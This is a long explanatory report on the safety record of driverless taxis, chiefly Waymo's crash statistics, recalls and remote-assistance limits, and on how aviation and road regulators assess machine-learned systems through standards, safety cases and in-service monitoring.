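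The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that, beyond the traffic jams, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to clear when assistants deal with each car separately.

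Such a service can fail quickly when cars ask for help more often. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving, they make about 39 requests a minute and hardly ever wait. If dark traffic lights make them ask after every two minutes, 280 moving cars are enough to keep every assistant busy. The other 520 cars stand still, waiting for help or getting it, and each request takes nearly four minutes.

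A company can plan for an average number of requests if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. But a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update affects many cars at once. Adding assistants helps, but a company that staffed for the worst hour would leave most of them idle otherwise. Waymo instead introduced alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to signal to cars that an area has lost power, so that the cars send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but other events could still cause a surge.

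### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to intervene. Experiments on visual search suggest how much rarity matters. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. As a share of all pictures, the misses were:

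0.5 × 0.07 = 3.5%

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%

When the tools became 50 times rarer, misses became only about 12 times rarer. If supervisors behave similarly, a more reliable machine still makes the whole system safer, but by less than the machine itself improves. A company that tested its supervisors in a simulator with frequent failures might also be misled, expecting them to miss 7 per cent of failures when they miss 30 per cent in service.

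At that rate a supervisor would be a weak safeguard. If a controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the supervisor misses 30 per cent of those failures, one gets through about every 330,000 hours. With the independent automatic safeguard considered earlier, one gets through every billion hours. The supervisor's true miss rate could be higher or lower, because driving differs from searching pictures and a failure once in 100,000 hours is far rarer than anything in the experiment.

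### How much better supervision helps

Defenders of human supervision can argue that many of these problems come from poor design and that longer warnings, monitoring and training would reduce them, and the evidence partly supports this.

In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers at 120 km/h were given either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. They first acted after an average of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds respectively, so the longer warning left them about 1.2 seconds more to finish the manoeuvre. In another study, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first action to keep collisions within the researchers' limit. Much longer warnings add little, and people may mistake a very early one for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the warning to the driver and the situation.

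The recommended warning times in the studies compared averaged about 8.7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 290 metres. A car can give that much notice before it leaves its mapped area or a motorway ends, but not when its network fails to recognise a lorry, because it does not detect the error.

Monitoring helps with inattention, which contributed to the Tempe crash. The test-track reminders kept drivers watching the road, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) describes a promising training method. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people alert to rare targets afterwards. The sessions mainly made people readier to report a target, so they can also increase false alarms. Airlines and taxi companies could run such sessions in simulators,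 but most private car owners will never attend one.

People can help most when a decision can wait. A remote assistant can spend ten seconds working out whether a road is closed, as long as the car has stopped where it blocks nobody. If a child runs into the road, the car has to respond within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a remote assistant.

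## What has driverless operation on public roads shown?

Remote help comes too slowly for emergencies, so a driverless taxi must handle them alone. Waymo has by far the longest record of driverless operation in the United States, with 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its taxis had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer involving any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

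These figures describe the whole service, including its maps, sensors, remote assistants and limited operating domain. Even so, they are the best evidence so far that a machine with learned components can drive in complex surroundings and hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

### Building the human benchmark

Data on human and driverless crashes come from different sources. A federal order requires driverless-car companies to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In about 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reports, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Data on human crashes come from police reports, which leave out most collisions this minor. Waymo therefore compares only more serious outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

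To calculate the human rate, its researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where the taxis operate and divide by the miles people drive there. They leave out freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A taxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has also crashed once in 100, so counting vehicles makes the human and taxi rates comparable.

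The researchers then adjust for where the taxis drive. Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city's average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 per million miles.

This adjustment makes the taxis look better, but it is justified, because anyone who drove those streets would face the higher risk.

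The last step adjusts for human crashes that are never reported to the police. These make up 32 per cent of injury crashes by a federal estimate, so the researchers multiply the human injury rate by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). This gives a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. The researchers make no such adjustment when comparing serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

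### Fifty-eight expected, three observed

Multiplying the miles driven in each area by the local human rate gives the number of serious crashes expected of average drivers. The number Waymo's cars actually had can be calculated from the company's own rates and percentages.

| Area | Million miles | Human rate per million miles | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
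| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |

The expected crashes add up to 57 rather than 58 because the published rates are rounded. Waymo's more exact figures, 55 fewer crashes and a 94.8 per cent reduction, give 55 ÷ 0.948 = 58 expected crashes and 3 observed.

Three is a small number, so chance could have affected it considerably. If crashes happen independently, a fleet with a long-run average of 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. A fleet with an average of 0.62 would have three or more equally rarely. These are the limits of the usual 95 per cent interval:

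0.62 ÷ 58 = 1% and 8.8 ÷ 58 = 15%

Waymo's serious-crash rate is therefore 85 to 99 per cent lower than the human rate. For crashes causing any injury, the same method gives about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent.

More than half of the expected serious crashes come from San Francisco, so an error in that city's benchmark would matter most. Without San Francisco, there was one serious crash against 25 expected, and the reduction is still at least 78 per cent. Some serious crashes may also be missing, because Waymo judges severity from the police report and marks the case "unknown" if it has not obtained one. About 40 would have to be missing before the difference from human drivers could plausibly be due to chance.

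### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo chose the method and did the calculation, which is a reason for caution. But it publishes the data behind the results, and the crash reports are federal records, so outsiders can repeat the work. Its researchers also published earlier versions in a peer-reviewed journal. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The benchmark has since changed and the mileage has grown 38-fold, but the advantage has stayed about the same.

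Insurance claims are a partial check because they depend on who was liable as well as on what happened. According to Waymo, a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles. A larger study covered 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer such claims than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90 per cent compared with drivers of recent car models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo staff also worked on these studies.

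The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is a more independent source. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that a July 2026 IIHS study found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people report to police. That reduction is still large, though smaller than Waymo's 82 per cent, which measures a different outcome.

The public mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark does not adjust for time of day, even though people crash more often late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving in it.

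The benchmark is also the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the standard in the new UN rules is a competent and careful driver. Waymo uses a sober, attentive driver as a standard when it tests how its software avoids collisions, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's crash rate is probably still lower than theirs. To match even the upper end of Waymo's interval, careful drivers would need 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than average. That seems unlikely, because the count includes crashes that other people cause, and a careful driver can avoid only some of those.

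A harder problem is that the total combines years of different software. In October 2025 the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that pace and its average crash rates, it would have about six injury crashes a month, but a serious crash only about once every ten months. People would soon notice an update that doubled the rate of injury crashes, but one that made serious crashes several times more likely could stay in use for months before anyone could detect the change in the statistics.

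### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo's figures also show which kinds of injury crash its cars avoid.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

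Jang tested this without mileage data by comparing the mix of driverless cars' crashes, rather than their frequency, with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. He assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators' federal reports and used a language model to sort the written descriptions into standard crash types. The comparison covers only 2021 to 2024, the years for which human data exist.

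Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on which crashes count as reportable. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, compared with a ratio of one to one for human drivers.

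Jang's ratio would exaggerate how well driverless cars drive if they brake abruptly and cause other vehicles to hit them. Jang checked for this and found that driverless cars were not unusually likely to be standing still when another vehicle hit them from behind. That is only mildly reassuring, because a car can brake too hard without stopping.

Another weakness of the reports is that the operators write them. Damage records showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, working from the companies' descriptions, classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end comparison. Judging fault from the written accounts alone is likely to understate the driverless car's share of the blame.

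Jang also found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. An empty taxi has no occupants to injure, which explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Empty cars explain a smaller share of Waymo's overall safety advantage, because most of that advantage comes from having fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, the same as injuries.

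### Deaths

At the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A car would have to drive about that far without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

Waymo's cars have not gone that far without a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal.

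If there were only two deaths, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is 6.3 deaths over this distance, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is about twice the national rate, so the mileage cannot show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, nor does it show that they are more deadly. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

The 95 per cent fall in serious crashes implies an equal fall in deaths only if Waymo's serious crashes are no deadlier than other drivers'. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, two thirds of its serious crashes killed somebody. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the assumption that deaths fell as much.

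In both crashes somebody else ran into the Waymo, which is more informative than the count. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in a simulation of each. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from speeding and drunkenness, but simulating human drivers' crashes cannot reveal new kinds of deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

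### Tesla, Apollo Go and the missing denominators

No other operator has a record comparable to Waymo's. Jang notes that only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Under the strictest definition of driverless operation, Waymo accounts for 455 of the 456 incidents in his comparison. A looser definition adds about 120 incidents from other companies, including Cruise, which described its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

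Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that Jang compared. At first, an employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. Miles driven with this supervision are weaker evidence of what the software can do alone, so a fair comparison needs separate mileage and crash counts for cars with and without an employee on board. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely, so even a car without an employee on board may not be driving itself. A California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only driverless company with a permit to deploy its cars in the state, so Tesla's most direct comparison with Waymo has to come from other states.

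California's figures also show that other companies drive too little to prove much about safety. In the year to November 2025, all permit holders together logged 4.19 million driverless test miles. Average human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, so a company having none would be very weak evidence that its cars are safe.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go runs driverless taxis in Wuhan and other cities. Baidu announces large numbers of rides, but ride counts don't show how many miles the taxis drove, and the American reporting order does not cover crashes in China. Waymo's benchmark would not be a reliable comparison for Wuhan, because human crash rates vary widely between cities. The human rate of serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Comparing Apollo Go with human drivers would require its driverless mileage, its injuries by severity,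 and the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

The evidence that driverless taxis are safer than people is about one company, Waymo. It doesn't show that Tesla's taxis are safer too, because Tesla relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, passing close to pupils getting off. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation that October, reasoning that a fleet that had driven so many miles had very probably done this before.

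Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 such violations in Austin and asked whether the company had stopped operating at certain times, as requested. Waymo's published record shows no serious crashes in Austin, compared with about four expected from human drivers.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars detected the need to stop for a school bus, but in some circumstances set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, which had already received an update.

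The violations continued in January 2026, when, according to the NTSB's investigation, Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin on the 12th and 14th. In the first case a remote assistant had given the car a wrong answer, so correcting the driving software alone might not have prevented the violation. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry, which has not yet reached a finding, will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

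A fault like this hardly shows up in crash statistics. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, and wrongly passes one in fifty. It would commit four violations a week, or about 200 a year. If one violation in a thousand injured a child, the fleet would injure a child this way about once every five years. In that time, at Waymo's average rate, it would have about 350 other injury crashes.

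Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and we can't tell whether they do it more often than driverless taxis without knowing how often each encounters one. A low injury rate does not fully address the problem, because the rule exists so that children can cross without judging whether a driver will stop. A car that breaks it takes that protection away even when it hits nobody. The violations also continued after Waymo tried to correct them, which suggests that the company could not reliably predict what its correction would achieve.

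A different case shows how much the choice of standard matters. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The car may have reacted faster than any person could once the child appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

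### Freeway work zones

Waymo's trouble with road works began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone on a freeway. Five more such events followed on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said he had "felt utterly helpless".

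In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the work zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second is a fault of judgement more than perception. Swerving away from a truck is normally right, but not into a closed lane where people are working.

Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but those in the Bay Area didn't begin returning until about the end of July.

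| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| Early November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| Week of 16 November | Waymo halts freeway driving throughout the country |
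| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) says the Burlingame incident happened a few days after the update. If that is right, the update, which was the third attempted fix, failed within a week. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that another Waymo appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol.

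The first November recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signal, which a human driver would normally remember, but the officer was then briefly hidden from view. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had completed the update for hand signals by 6 November. It was still working on the freeway remedy on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

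Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but eleven incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of almost one in four per incursion. Road workers are most at risk, and they have no say in whether the taxis use the freeway.

The incidents also came in groups, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, as one would expect of cars that run the same software.

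### Losing permission for one kind of road

California's order applies only to freeways and lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. In 2023, by contrast, the state suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after the crash in San Francisco. Officials in that case also had reason to doubt what the company had told them.

The evidence supports the narrower order. On surface streets, a ban would send many passengers back to human drivers, who have serious crashes far more often. On freeways, nobody can say whether a ban would increase or reduce deaths, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical result. The 95 per cent reduction is therefore not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where the failures kept recurring.

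A general ban on driverless taxis would be open to the strong objection that regulators are punishing visible mistakes and ignoring invisible benefits. That objection is much weaker against a restriction on one part of the operating domain, such as freeways, particularly when two rounds of changes had already failed to stop the same mistake. The operator can also keep every car off the freeway at once, without knowing what is wrong with the software.

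School buses are harder to avoid. Waymo could keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, but buses stop on ordinary streets all over the city. With a fault like that, a regulator has to decide whether a good average safety record excuses a particular violation while the company works on a fix. The regulator can't decide this from crash totals and needs evidence of how the system behaves in that specific situation.

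## What evidence do aviation and vehicle regulators accept?

Aviation regulators had to deal with rare software failures long before machine learning. They require the developer to show that a program does everything its requirements call for and nothing else. The standard for this is DO-178C, which dates from 2011 and applies in the United States and Europe. Regulators don't ask for a software failure rate, because no feasible test can show that a program fails only once in a billion hours.

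### Every line of code needs a reason

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the chain of documents behind the most critical software. Engineers turn requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements, and finally source code. A reviewer must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect even if it works.

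The amount of testing depends on the harm a failure could do. For example, an airliner's spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down after landing, might be allowed to open only if the wheels carry weight and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has selected reverse thrust.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover | Fewest tests for the spoiler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
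| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changes the result by itself | 4 |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | Each decision goes both ways | 2 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Each statement runs | 1 |

Level D, for minor effects, has no such coverage requirement, and Level E is for software that cannot affect safety. These are the four tests for Level A:

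| Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reverse thrust | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| No | Yes | No | Shut |
| Yes | No | No | Shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open |

The first two tests differ only in weight, the first and third only in wheel spin, and the last two only in reverse thrust. Engineers write such tests from the requirements. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

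### Where a trained network does not fit

Suppose a developer wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images. The requirement for the whole system is easy to write, for example that the reported position must be accurate to within ten metres. The later steps cause trouble:

- High-level requirements: nobody can describe what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so a collection of images has to do much of this work.
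- Low-level requirements: the detailed design consists of numbers that training produced, and engineers cannot trace any of them to a requirement.
- Source code: the instructions that multiply and add these numbers are easy to trace, but they could be the same in a network that recognises cats.
- Unwanted functions: a reviewer cannot tell whether some of the numbers produce a response that nobody asked for.
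- Test coverage: a single image can run nearly all the code.

The main difficulty is the missing link between the requirements and the numbers. Zietsman instead attributes the problem largely to AI being non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs. Many chatbots are non-deterministic, but a network that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer to the same image. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect.

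The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case, because its original table of advice supplies the correct answers. Katz and colleagues could prove properties of its networks, and Christensen and colleagues could store the mistakes of similar networks. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites proofs about an ACAS Xu network as an example of verification evidence. But it requires developers to show that the mathematical model behind such a proof, including its assumptions about the surroundings, is valid. A proof that assumes ideal distance readings, for instance, would need evidence about the real sensors.

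### Europe's framework for learned systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a framework for evidence that could fill these gaps. EASA (2026) sorts AI into three main levels by its relationship to its user. It also has a Level 0, below these, for software that processes information without any link to a decision.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The AI helps a person to gather information or decide |
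| 2: cooperation | The AI decides or acts under human oversight |
| 3: advanced automation | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

In the framework, learning assurance partly replaces tracing requirements to code. The developer gives evidence about how people selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how well the network handles new or disturbed inputs. The developer must also control which version is in service, since retraining produces a different network.

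This evidence depends on a defined operating domain. Suppose the developer of the runway network divides light, visibility, runway type and angle of approach into five categories each, giving 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A test set of 100,000 images, spread evenly, has 160 for each combination. If the network makes no mistakes, the developer can rule out error rates above about 2 per cent in any one combination (3 ÷ 160), provided that the images are independent. Many images from one landing would provide much less evidence. The developer could exclude night landings, which would remove the need for night images but make the system less useful.

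The framework also includes risk mitigation for the uncertainty that remains. For example, a second instrument could check the network's output, or the system could hand over to a conventional program. EASA expects a person "in the loop" to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery, and warns that their presence alone is not enough.

None of this guarantees approval. EASA says the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, offers usable objectives but not definitive guidance. Its partial trials include Daedalean's visual landing system and automatic taxiing with Boeing. EASA also observed that some applicants are returning to AI that relies on written knowledge because of aviation's high safety standards.

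On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and EASA wants them to support a framework that can later extend to other parts of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and covers Level 3 operations, in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA calls it a "vector of exploration", so it does not amount to permission to fly such systems. EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 lists no approved learned system.

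### A standard that stops at Level C

The joint committee's standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give developers an accepted way to show that they have built a learned component properly. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any component that the safety assessment places above Level C.

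US guidance allows a major failure condition about once per 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The runway network might qualify for the standard if it only gave pilots an extra check in clear weather. If an aircraft relied on the network alone to land in fog, a wrong position could kill everyone on board, so the developer could not use the standard.

Developers may still be able to use learned components in more critical functions. Aviation's guidelines for whole systems allow a Level C component to share a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if another, independent component meets Level A. A network could then propose a flight path, and a conventional program with its own sensors could check it, as in runtime assurance.

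The committee began work in 2019 and received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. In August 2025 it planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but Zietsman gives a target of December 2026. Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones, will take longer. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a June 2027 target for an analysis of what the standard would need to cover it. The method therefore has no agreed route to approval in aircraft yet.

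### The UN rules for automated driving

Road regulators have gone further. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is designed for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a treaty that also includes the United States, and takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law.

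The United Nations notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the working party's secretary also expects it to take effect in January and said a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks".

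The law firm Sidley described the January 2026 draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have five main duties:

- They must run a safety management system from development to use on the road, and auditors must check it.
- They must present a safety case that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk within its operating domain.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that each kind of test is credible. For a simulator, this means knowing where its results stop being reliable.
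- They must monitor vehicles in service, report serious events to the authorities and use what they learn.
- They must fit equipment that records safety data and lets investigators retrieve it in a standard format.

The draft also contains requirements for driving behaviour, such as that the system "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical limits. It requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. If Cruise's taxi had followed that rule, it would not have dragged the woman underneath it.

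### Why there is no driving test

The automated driving rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted them, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Commission's 2022 rules, published on EUR-Lex, already required manufacturers to supplement tests with safety documentation because automated driving systems are so complex.

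A fixed test works well for brakes, because a car that stops quickly on one dry track will stop quickly on another. Driving varies too much for a fixed test to work as well. A system that passes 100 independently chosen scenarios could still fail 3 per cent of others chosen the same way. If the regulator publishes the scenarios in advance, a developer can train the network on them, and passing is then much weaker evidence that the system will drive safely on other streets.

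The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, supported adopting the draft rules but objected that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful" driver and that the draft did not define how much validation is enough. It also argued that rules about a company's processes do not set a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers rely on personal judgement too. Carmakers have an interest in lighter regulation, but this objection is sound because two competent assessors could read the same file and reach different verdicts.

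According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified in September 2026 that some requirements in the adopted text of Regulation 185 had no matching provisions for assessment. A guidance document is meant to make assessors more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the vote on it is expected in March, after the regulation takes effect.

American law is a further obstacle because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal safety standards must be objective and specific. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the UN text as law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones.

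### A safety case for stopping at a school bus

A safety case is made up of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as material that establishes facts, and an argument as the reasoning that connects them. The following invented fragment concerns a driverless taxi behind a school bus.

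| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi wrongly passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | It can do so only if its network misses the bus's signals or its driving rules let it move despite them |
| Evidence about the network | It detected the signals in all 3,000 recorded encounters that developers had kept out of training |
| Evidence about the rules | A proof shows that the taxi never moves while the network reports a signal |
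| Assumption most likely to fail | When the network stops reporting a signal, the signal has ended |

The figures are consistent, since 3,000 encounters without a miss support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a week could pass about ten of them a year and stay within the limit.

Suppose a passing lorry hides the bus's stop arm and lights for two seconds. The network correctly detects no visible signal, the rules allow the taxi to move, and the taxi drives past the children. All the evidence is still true, but it does not support the claim, because a system that can detect a signal may still misjudge when it ends. Waymo's recall over an officer's hand signal involved a similar mistake.

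Engineers can program the taxi to treat the signal as active until it clearly detects that the lights are off. The argument also leaves out remote assistants, who can misjudge a bus too, as one did in Austin. A complete safety case would need evidence about the assistants' error rate, or a rule that they cannot overrule a detected signal.

### Looking for evidence that the claim is false

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team that has to show its taxi is safe will collect encounters in which the taxi stopped, and has less reason to look for lorries that hide the signals. Leveson recommended that analysts try to show that a system is *unsafe*.

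In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that led to the fire. The Nimrod did not use machine learning, but a developer whose self-driving taxis have driven millions of miles without a death could easily make the same assumption.

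Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers should check them. DO-178C requires more independent checking for more dangerous software, and the UN rules include outside audits. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders examine each safety case for gaps and check that its evidence is authentic. Independent review helps, but the Nimrod review found that the independent adviser on that aircraft's safety case had not done the job properly. Reviewers are more useful if they can run their own tests and are paid for finding faults, because an audit alone may only confirm that the documents are in order.

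Monitoring in service is a stronger answer, because events on the road do not depend on anyone's expectations. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, written for British regulators, would have manufacturers specify what they must monitor to check the arguments in their own safety case. The taxi could record every case in which a signal disappears while the bus stands still, and staff could compare each one with later images. If vehicles hide the signal in one encounter in a hundred, a fleet that meets 200 buses a week would record about two cases a week. The company would learn of the faulty assumption within days, long before it showed in injury statistics.

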